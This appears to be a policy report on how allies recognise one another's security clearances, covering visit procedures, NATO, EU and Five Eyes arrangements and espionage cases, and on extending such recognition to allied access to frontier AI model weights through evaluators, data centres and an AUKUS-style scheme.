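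Some of these agreements are not public. A British defence minister told Parliament in March 2000 that the 1961 agreement was itself classified and that Britain could not release it without US agreement (Hansard, 2000). The American rulebook for contractors (eCFR) does not list the countries that have agreements with the United States, because some of them asked for confidentiality.

Under the same rulebook, a bilateral agreement does not commit either government to share anything, and it does not authorise anyone to release classified material. DSCU (2024), a Pentagon university that trains officials who work on arms sales and military aid, teaches that there is "potential access" if giving access is in America's interest and the recipient can protect the information. A security agreement helps to meet only the second condition.

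### A British engineer visits an American company

Suppose Hannah, the hypothetical British researcher, now works as an engineer for a British defence contractor and holds an SC clearance. She needs to read a SECRET test report at an American company that works for the Pentagon. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Industry Security Assurance Centre* and DCSA's *FAQs — International Operations* describe the two halves of the process.

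1. Hannah fills in a request for visit, which names the site, the subject and an American government or military contact.
2. Her company's security officer checks that her clearance will remain valid throughout the visit, and sends the form to the Ministry of Defence's International Visits Control Office.
3. That office completes its part and forwards the request to the British embassy in Washington.
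4. The embassy enters the request in the Pentagon's Foreign Visits System and so provides the security assurance.
5. A Pentagon visits office reviews the request, and an official with authority over the information decides whether to release it.
6. The visits office notifies the American company, which can still decline to receive her.

Under the US Department of Defense's *Visits and Assignments of Foreign Nationals* (2005), the assurance must confirm that Hannah has a clearance and a need-to-know, and that her government will protect the information under the agreement between the two countries.

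Only Britain has investigated Hannah. The American government checks that the assurance came from the British government and that her clearance is high enough for the report, but it does not investigate her again. The American company relies in turn on the notice from the visits office, which lists her clearance.

The decision to release the report is separate. According to a US Department of Defense handbook, the visit request is used both to deliver the assurance and to consider what the visitor should see. Whatever clearance Hannah holds, the deciding official cannot release information above the level that American disclosure policy allows for Britain. If she held DV but the policy allowed release only up to SECRET on that subject, she could not see anything classified higher.

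The review has three possible results.

| Decision | What it means | What Hannah may see |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | The visit supports an American government programme | Whatever the approval specifies |
| Non-sponsored | The Pentagon declines to decide because the visit does not support a government programme | What the company's export authorisation covers, provided Britain has given its assurance |
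| Denied | The Pentagon refuses to disclose the information | Only what is already public |

Approval for a government programme can also replace an export licence. The UK government's *United Kingdom / United States of America Defense Trade Cooperation Treaty* (2020) describes another route, which lets certain defence goods and information move between approved sites and staff in the two countries without an American licence. Both routes remove a licensing requirement, but an official still has to decide that Hannah should see the report.

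If the visit goes ahead, Hannah may read the test report but not a SECRET file on another programme, even if it is kept in the same cabinet. She may not see a document with the American marking NOFORN, which bars release to foreigners, or a French report that France has not agreed to share with Britain. She also may not take the test report home. If her company needs a copy, the two governments must approve how it is sent.

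The contractor rulebook bars the company from telling a foreign visitor how much access the government has authorised or what restrictions it has imposed. This may stop her from working out what her hosts are hiding, but it also means she cannot help keep the conversation within the limits, so every American engineer in the meeting has to know them and keep to them.

The approval would not let the American company hire her. If the company did hire her and she needed US classified information, she would need the limited access authorisation that the United States gives to some non-citizens. DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* asks applicants to send any foreign clearance certificate, but the agency still carries out its own investigation, of the type it otherwise used for Top Secret, even though the authorisation only gives access up to Secret. Her British clearance was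 enough for a day's visit, but it would be little more than a supporting document when she applied for this authorisation.

### NATO and the European Union

Hannah would have an easier time if the American company hired her to work on a NATO contract. The British government could confirm her clearance to DCSA, and after a briefing she could read the NATO information the contract required. Even if that included NATO SECRET documents, she would still have no right to read US Secret ones.

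A national clearance can count across NATO because the alliance has its own classification levels and common security rules. Its members promise in a treaty to clear their own nationals before giving them access to NATO information at CONFIDENTIAL or above. They also agree to help with one another's clearance procedures on request, according to a copy of the treaty on the contracts site Law Insider. British departments issue NATO certificates only to staff who already hold SC or DV and need a certificate, for instance to attend a classified meeting. The certificate confirms the British clearance in a form NATO recognises.

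NATO's treaty allows members to make separate agreements about their own information. Britain and the United States still need their 1961 agreement because NATO membership gives neither country a right to the other's national secrets.

The EU's rules work much the same way for information that belongs to the EU or that members share through it. Britain, no longer a member, signed a separate agreement with the EU in December 2020 on protecting classified information. It allows the EU to share information with Britain but, like the bilateral agreements, does not require it to.

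| | Bilateral agreement | NATO | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information covered | What either government provides, or produces under the agreement | NATO's own, and what members share through it | The EU's own, and what members share through it |
| Who vets people | The two governments | Each member state | Each member state |
| Common minimum standard for vetting | Usually none | Yes | Yes |
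| Who inspects | The two security authorities, by arrangement | NATO's security office | EU security staff |
| Release to outsiders | With the originator's consent | With the originator's consent | With the originator's consent |

The main weakness of bilateral agreements is that they lack a common vetting standard. An agreement published by the Government of Canada (2026) defines a clearance as a country's decision under its own laws and regulations. Under that wording, a government could shorten its checks or stop interviewing applicants, and its partner would still receive a valid confirmation of the clearance.

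Partners can object in talks or share less, and a government that values receiving its allies' secrets has good reason to avoid both. NATO and the EU can do more, because they can check a member's practice against a written minimum standard. But they still rely on each country to apply that standard honestly to each person it vets.

### What is public about the Five Eyes

The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand share intelligence through a partnership called the Five Eyes. It grew out of a 1946 agreement between Britain and the United States to share intercepted communications. The NSA's *UKUSA Agreement Release* includes papers from 1946, a revised agreement from 1955, a 1959 appendix on security and distribution, and a 1961 appendix on working with the other three countries.

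These papers are more than 60 years old and concern one kind of intelligence, so they cannot show how the five governments treat one another's clearances today. Most of that practice remains secret. Staff on loan from one intelligence agency to another may well get access with little of Hannah's paperwork, but this may not be true of an engineer at a private company.

The published rules for industry do not generally favour Britain's Five Eyes intelligence partners. The Ministry of Defence tells British contractors to allow at least six weeks for requests to visit the United States, Canada or Australia, and four for New Zealand, Germany, Sweden or Turkey. The six-week waits are among the longest on the list, possibly because those three countries receive more requests or because the visits involve more sensitive work.

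### Delays

Hannah should allow at least seven weeks. The request has to be in the Pentagon's system at least 30 working days before the visit, and the Ministry of Defence wants it five working days before that. DCSA's guidance gives 21 working days, but she would do better to follow the longer British figure. Once the request reaches the embassy, the British visits office gets no further updates, so she has to ask her American host what has happened to it. The Pentagon stops processing ordinary requests for a time around New Year.

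An emergency visit request takes about two weeks, but British officials accept one only in exceptional circumstances and with a letter of justification. A recurring approval is better for regular work, since it covers visits to a named site on a named subject for up to a year.

Some European governments have gone further with an agreement on restructuring the defence industry, which lets security officers arrange visits directly with one another for information up to SECRET, as long as the project is on an agreed list. This saves weeks, and the governments have already made the difficult decision about what to share. Other close allies could probably do the same for long-running joint projects.

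A long approval creates its own risk. If Britain withdrew Hannah's clearance three months into a year of recurring visits, the Americans would find out only if somebody told them. DCSA requires American companies to amend a request when a visitor leaves or loses her eligibility, but that depends on the company acting promptly. DCSA also requires a foreign company's facility clearance to be reconfirmed every year. An automatic message whenever a country suspended a clearance would be safer, but it would require linking databases that governments have good reason to keep separate.

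### Nationality and restricted markings

Access to an ally's information can depend on nationality as well as clearance. UK government guidance allows dual nationals with British nationality to see an ally's information without asking the ally, provided there is no actual or potential conflict of loyalty. At TOP SECRET, access is likely to be limited to people whose only nationality is British or that of the ally. A British-Canadian engineer with DV could therefore work on a British TOP SECRET project but be unable to see the American part of it.

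People without British nationality face a stricter rule. If Jun, the hypothetical Chinese researcher, held an SC clearance in London, Britain would usually need written approval from the US government before showing him American information at CONFIDENTIAL or SECRET. The rule works only if British staff check both his nationality and the origin of each document.

American arms export law adds a further check on people with more than one nationality. A US State Department note to Britain about a change in those rules offers some relief. It says that people with British clearances "may be given access" to classified American defence items, consistent with the 1961 agreement. But the note is not binding in international law, and "may" leaves the decision to American officials.

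Markings such as NOFORN and UK EYES ONLY can exclude an ally's citizen even if he holds the highest clearance and no other nationality. Governments need these markings because some information would embarrass them in front of allies or reveal a source an ally might recognise. But an official who is unsure what he may release has an incentive to add one, because a wrong disclosure could end his career and nobody is likely to discipline him for excluding an ally unnecessarily. Two teams on a joint project can then duplicate each other's work because neither is allowed to read the other's results.

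### Information from several countries

A report that combines several countries' information is harder still to share. Each country keeps control of what it contributed, so anyone who wants to pass the report on needs consent from all of them. This rule goes back to at least 1950. A record from that year, published by the US State Department, describes Britain seeking American consent before giving a third country information of American or joint origin. The record also treats Britain, the dominions and India as separate nations for one related agreement.

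Suppose an American report draws on information from Britain, France and Japan, and the United States wants to show it to Australia. If each of the three source countries would agree to nine in ten such requests, and they decide independently, the chance that all three agree is about 73%. Actual approval rates may be higher or lower, but each additional source gives another official the power to refuse, and the wait lasts until the slowest government replies.

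Officials can sometimes remove one country's contribution and share the rest. This is easy when the contribution is a paragraph, but much harder when a conclusion relies on evidence from every country involved. Writers can avoid some of this difficulty by keeping sources separate from the start, or by asking for permission to share when they first receive the information.

### Relying on another country's vetting

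Hannah is also keeping the payments from the start-up in Shenzhen secret. If she got her SC clearance by leaving them off her questionnaire, the British assurance that she holds it would be accurate, but it would mislead the Americans about the fact they would most want to know.

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had been spying for the Soviet Union since 1941, became a British subject in 1942 and went to the United States the following year with the British team working on the atomic bomb. The Americans accepted Britain's word that it had cleared him. MI5 had reports that he was a communist, but it judged the risk to be small and did not share its doubts with the Americans. Fuchs went on to give the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb.

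Fuchs's case came before the modern agreements, but they would not have fixed the main problem, because an assurance gives the result of the vetting and leaves out the doubts. An American official who had read the file might have kept him away from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. But wartime officials badly wanted his skills and might have taken the same risk.

Allies could ask each other for more than confirmation that a person is cleared. A government could disclose that it had granted a clearance with conditions, or against its investigators' advice, without sharing the vetting file. The case of Peter Mandelson shows why a partner might want this information. Governments may resist because such disclosures would expose private information and invite arguments about their judgement. They may also worry that an ally would keep the information and use it for another purpose.

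Checking every foreign visitor again is not a realistic alternative, because a visitor's own government is usually better placed to judge. An American investigator looking into Hannah's life in Manchester would depend on British records and cooperation, and might get the same answer several months later.

More thorough initial vetting would also miss people who become disloyal later. Jeffrey Delisle worked in Canadian military intelligence and had a Top Secret clearance. In 2007, after his marriage broke down, he walked into the Russian embassy in Ottawa and offered to sell secrets. He had access to a computer system that Canada shared with its Five Eyes partners, so he could sell their intelligence as well as Canada's. He continued until police arrested him in January 2012, and a court sentenced him to 20 years in prison in 2013.

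None of the allies had vetted Delisle or was in a position to notice his troubles at home. They might have been able to notice that he could copy text from a secure computer to a floppy disk, which is how he got it out, because an ally's inspectors can check a disk drive far more easily than a stranger's loyalty.

The amount of access mattered too. Hannah's hosts would choose one report for her to read and stay in the room with her, so even if she were a spy, she could betray little. Delisle could search a shared system for more than four years, and Canada's allies had no similar way to limit what he took.

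## Allied access to AI weights and what existing agreements cover

Security-of-information agreements protect classified information that governments hold or share. Most frontier weights are unclassified and belong to companies, so a clearance usually has no legal effect on whether an engineer may use them, at home or in an allied country. The table applies the existing rules to four situations, using Britain as the ally.

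| Situation | What governs access | Legal effect of a clearance | Who vets local technicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's own staff use unclassified weights in London | US export law and the developer's rules | None | The developer or its cloud company |
| A contractor adapts a model for classified US work | US secrecy and disclosure rules, and the agreement with Britain if the US shares the model | Necessary, but gives no right to access | The US government, or Britain at a British site |
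| A British official tests an unreleased model | A voluntary arrangement with the developer | None, unless the test involves classified information | Whoever runs the machines |
| A British data centre stores the weights | US export law, British law and the developer's contract | None | The data-centre operator |

### An American developer's London office

Suppose Hannah, the hypothetical British engineer, leaves her defence contractor for the London office of an American AI developer. Her Security Check (SC) clearance would normally lapse, because no government department is responsible for her new post. Even if she kept it, Britain would have no reason to confirm it to the United States, since she would not be requesting access to classified material.

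Sending model weights from the United States to London is an export, but it normally needs no licence because the US control list has no entry for model weights. The developer decides who in London can access them, subject to British equality and data-protection law. It vets its own technicians or relies on a cloud company to do so, and neither company can search MI5's records.

The Commerce Department can change this quickly. Its June 2026 letter applied to all foreign persons and made no exception for cleared allies. A British engineer in California with a DV clearance would have needed a licence to use Fable 5, but an American colleague without a clearance would not.

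### A model adapted for classified American work

The agreements apply once the weights contain classified information. If a Pentagon contractor trained a commercial model further on SECRET reports, officials would have good reason to classify the new weights at the same level, because language models can reproduce passages of their training text. The original weights would stay unclassified, and the developer could keep selling access to them.

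The Pentagon would have to approve the adapted model's release before sharing it with Britain. GAO's *Technology Release and Foreign Disclosure* (2026) examines the process for such decisions, which also covers arms for more than 100 foreign governments and international organisations. Hannah would need a clearance, a British security assurance and a task that required the model, and an official could still refuse her access.

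These rules suit documents better than models. An official can show Hannah one report and withhold another, but a model trained on both may answer questions about either. If the reports include French or Japanese information, those countries must also consent. Nobody can reliably remove one country's information from the weights, so the contractor might have to retrain the model. It would be safer to keep the secrets out of the weights and let the model look up documents in a store that checks each user's permissions.

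### An allied evaluator

Britain's AI Security Institute tests unreleased American models with their developers' permission. In April 2024 the institute and its American counterpart agreed to test models jointly, share access to them and transfer experts. *US and UK sign deal to steer global AI safety standards*, an ITPro article, reported that they planned at least one joint exercise on a publicly accessible model. Neither institute appears to have published rules on how the other should protect a shared model or vet the people who test it.

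The AI Security Institute says on its careers page that not every role requires national security vetting, so a developer that gives it a model cannot assume that the evaluator holds a clearance. According to its advertisement for a *Principal Platform/ Product Security Engineer*, the institute was also still founding its security engineering team, so the protection of its own systems was unfinished at the time.

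In 2026 the institute lost access to some models and then regained it, apparently for reasons unrelated to staff vetting. The House of Lords' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister saying in June that the institute had been one of only a handful of organisations to test Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before their release. But no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1 when Anthropic released it on 1 September, according to a letter from the institute's director quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

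Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, a US official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. That aim would have applied even if every British evaluator had held DV clearance.

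NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that the White House relented in October. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was confident the institute could test the latest models but said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that the institute was by then testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

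A clearance could matter more for reading test results than for running the tests. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that in May the American institute made agreements with the three companies that allow testing in classified environments. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* notes that developers also supply versions with weaker safeguards. If officials classified a report on what such a version could do, a British evaluator would need both a clearance and permission to read it, even though the model was unclassified.

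The American institute may also struggle to run a joint vetting scheme. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the institute had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

OpenAI has agreed to give four private evaluators (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) the access each evaluation needs. This may include source code and model checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. The terms reported in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* do not mention clearances.

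### A data centre in an allied country

A data centre that only stores weights presents fewer problems than one that runs the model. US export law generally does not treat storing unclassified technology abroad as an export if the data stays encrypted end-to-end and the company does not store it in Russia or a country under a US arms embargo. If the developer kept the keys in California, a British technician who copied the disks would get nothing useful. But a chip normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, which makes the technician's physical access a serious risk.

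The operator vets its technicians under local employment law, and in Britain it cannot itself order a Counter Terrorist Check on them. A minister told the House of Lords that a cyber security bill, which was before Parliament in June, would regulate data centres. Regulation may encourage operators to check staff more carefully, but it would not by itself let them use MI5's records.

Britain's security agreements also would not give American officials a right to inspect a site that holds only commercial weights. The developer has to use its contract with the operator to secure inspection rights and set vetting standards. It could require checks like those the draft SL5 Standard sets for suppliers' engineers, but no government would confirm the result.

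A host government that wanted the weights could place an agent among the technicians it clears, so local clearances would offer little protection against it. This matters because America's partners in AI infrastructure extend well beyond the allies with which it shares most intelligence. Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the UK joined the United States in signing the San Francisco Declaration in November 2026, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026).

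The declaration is meant to protect sensitive AI technology and infrastructure, and it sets up working groups on security and other subjects. The reported terms do not cover staff vetting, though a working group could take it up. *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), Ya Libnan's repost of an Axios article, reports that an Emirati official had asked in July for trusted partners to help set the controls, so that all of them would apply similar standards.

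### The AUKUS exemption

The nearest precedent for easing allied access is an arms-export exemption under AUKUS, the security partnership that Australia, Britain and the United States announced in September 2021. Since 1 September 2024, approved organisations in the three countries have been able to exchange many American defence goods, designs and services without a State Department licence. Congress required this exemption once the department had certified that British and Australian export controls met American standards (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Arms Transfer Restrictions and AUKUS Cooperation*, 2026).

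The final rule is in the US State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025). An American company can send a controlled design to a company in Bristol without a licence if:

- the American company has registered with the State Department and the British one is an "Authorized User"
- the design stays within the three countries
- it is not on the Excluded Technology List
- the transfer is below the value at which Congress must receive notice, and does not involve making certain major military equipment abroad

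A British company applies to the Ministry of Defence to become an authorised user, and the ministry assesses the company with the US State Department. They look particularly at the risk of the company letting technology reach the wrong people, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *AUKUS* (2024). Freight companies and suppliers of raw materials must also enrol if they handle controlled items under the exemption. Enrolment can take up to 120 days, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Access types* (2024).

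The governments therefore vet organisations, and the exemption does not require every employee to hold a clearance. Clearances matter most for dual nationals. A British or Australian citizen with another nationality can receive classified defence items without a separate licence if she works for an authorised user and holds a clearance at SECRET or above from any of the three governments. She must also be in one of the three countries or serve in its armed forces, as JD Supra's *DDTC Issues Long Awaited Rule* notes.

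A British-Canadian engineer with SC could qualify under this rule, but would still have to satisfy the ordinary rules on classified information, including need-to-know. Jun, the hypothetical Chinese researcher, could not qualify even if Britain had cleared him, because he is not a British or Australian citizen.

The older rule in section 126.18 lets a foreign company rely on its own government's clearance of an employee when giving that employee access to controlled but unclassified military technology. An AI developer would want clearances to ease access to weights in the same way.

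The Excluded Technology List rules out much missile technology, some anti-tamper devices and some classified electronics for intelligence work. An early draft also named cluster munitions and the F-22 fighter, according to LexBlog's *DDTC Publishes Proposed ITAR Amendments to Enhance AUKUS Defense Trade* (2024). The State Department checked three months of licence requests for Britain and Australia and found that the list would rule out about 18% of them. It processed those requests in an average of 16.6 days. The final rule did not shorten the list, according to DLA Piper (2026).

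More than 700 British and Australian organisations had enrolled by the end of 2025 and could use the exemption, but this figure does not show how many did. In February 2026 American and Australian officials exchanged letters encouraging companies to use exemptions instead of "defaulting to licence applications", according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Utilising the AUKUS licence-free environment to support projects under AUKUS [and GWEO]* (2026). Companies were probably not already doing so, since officials would then have had little reason to encourage it.

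Companies may have good reasons to prefer a licence, because an official then decides whether the transfer is lawful. Under the exemption, the company has to interpret the excluded list itself and may face penalties if it gets this wrong. A company that rarely exports may also not think enrolment is worth the trouble.

A similar scheme could work for AI, but it would have to vet people as well as companies, because one employee with raw access can steal a model from a well-run developer. It would also need to cover Commerce Department rules. AUKUS status removes the need for State Department arms licences, so it would not have protected a British company from the Commerce Department's letter in June.

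Such a scheme could take years to set up, and a government can withdraw it. The AUKUS exemption took almost three years. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States cut back an older exemption for Canada in 1999 after unauthorised exports, and expanded it again in 2001 once Canada had tightened its controls.

### Options for extending recognition

If the most dangerous weights were classified, the existing agreements would apply to them. The government could classify them by contract if it owned or controlled them, or Congress could pass a law like the one that makes nuclear weapons designs secret no matter who produces them. Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposal for clearances and government-style facilities comes closest to this, but the idea that classification would make allied clearances count is an inference from how the agreements work. The strongest objection is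 that the developer's own non-citizen engineers would lose access to a model they had helped build, and the developer could no longer share the weights with uncleared staff at its cloud providers.

A protected category below classification would be less drastic. American nuclear law already has one, called Safeguards Information, which covers security details of nuclear plants. Private companies hold much of it, and people generally need a background check and a need-to-know to see it. In the SL5 Standard, Thiergart and colleagues propose a private version for AI called "SL5-protected information". A legal category that allies recognised would go further than this. Its main weakness is that Britain or Japan would need a matching category, and probably new powers to vet private staff, before either could confirm that an engineer met the standard.

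The proposal for an AI annex to existing security agreements is also an inference, modelled on the industrial annex that Britain and the United States added in 1984. The annex could list the jobs that give access to raw weights, set out which of each country's checks are equivalent for those jobs, and require prompt notice when a government withdraws its approval of someone. If the main agreement covered only classified information, the governments would have to amend it. The hardest objection is that neither government owns the weights. A developer could refuse access to an approved British engineer, and the White House could press a willing developer to exclude her. But security agreements have never guaranteed access to secrets either, and the developer would still learn something from Britain's confirmation that it could not find out for itself.

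Governments could instead recognise a common private standard. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* calls for shared benchmarks and processes for access to frontier models, mainly to make decisions about outside users and testers more accountable. The Just Security article on vetting foreign AI talent suggests that American developers adapt the government's 13 clearance guidelines for their most sensitive jobs. Neither proposes that allied governments accept the resulting vetting decisions.

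In October 2026 Britain and Canada agreed to work on compatible AI security standards "to enable recognition" and to explore staff exchanges, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*. In the United States, CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies that signed the White House accord agreed on 3 December to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January 2027. The published summary concerns controls on models, but the standards could also cover staff.

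The best argument against recognising private vetting is that a spy needs to get past only one employer. Suppose five companies accept one another's checks, and each independently catches 80% of planted candidates. A planted candidate who applied to all five would have a 67% chance of passing at least one, and could then use that approval at the others. Sharing refusals would make this harder, but would also spread one company's mistaken refusals to the others.

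A private standard would work better with a narrow annex on government checks. Companies would carry out most of the vetting, and each government would check its own records only for the few dozen people at a developer who could copy the weights. Those people would need to consent and be able to appeal to someone independent. Hannah's American employer could then learn, without seeing her file, whether Britain objected to her. If Britain had no objection, a future Commerce Department letter could exempt her by name or by level of vetting. The June letter did not exempt anyone on either basis.
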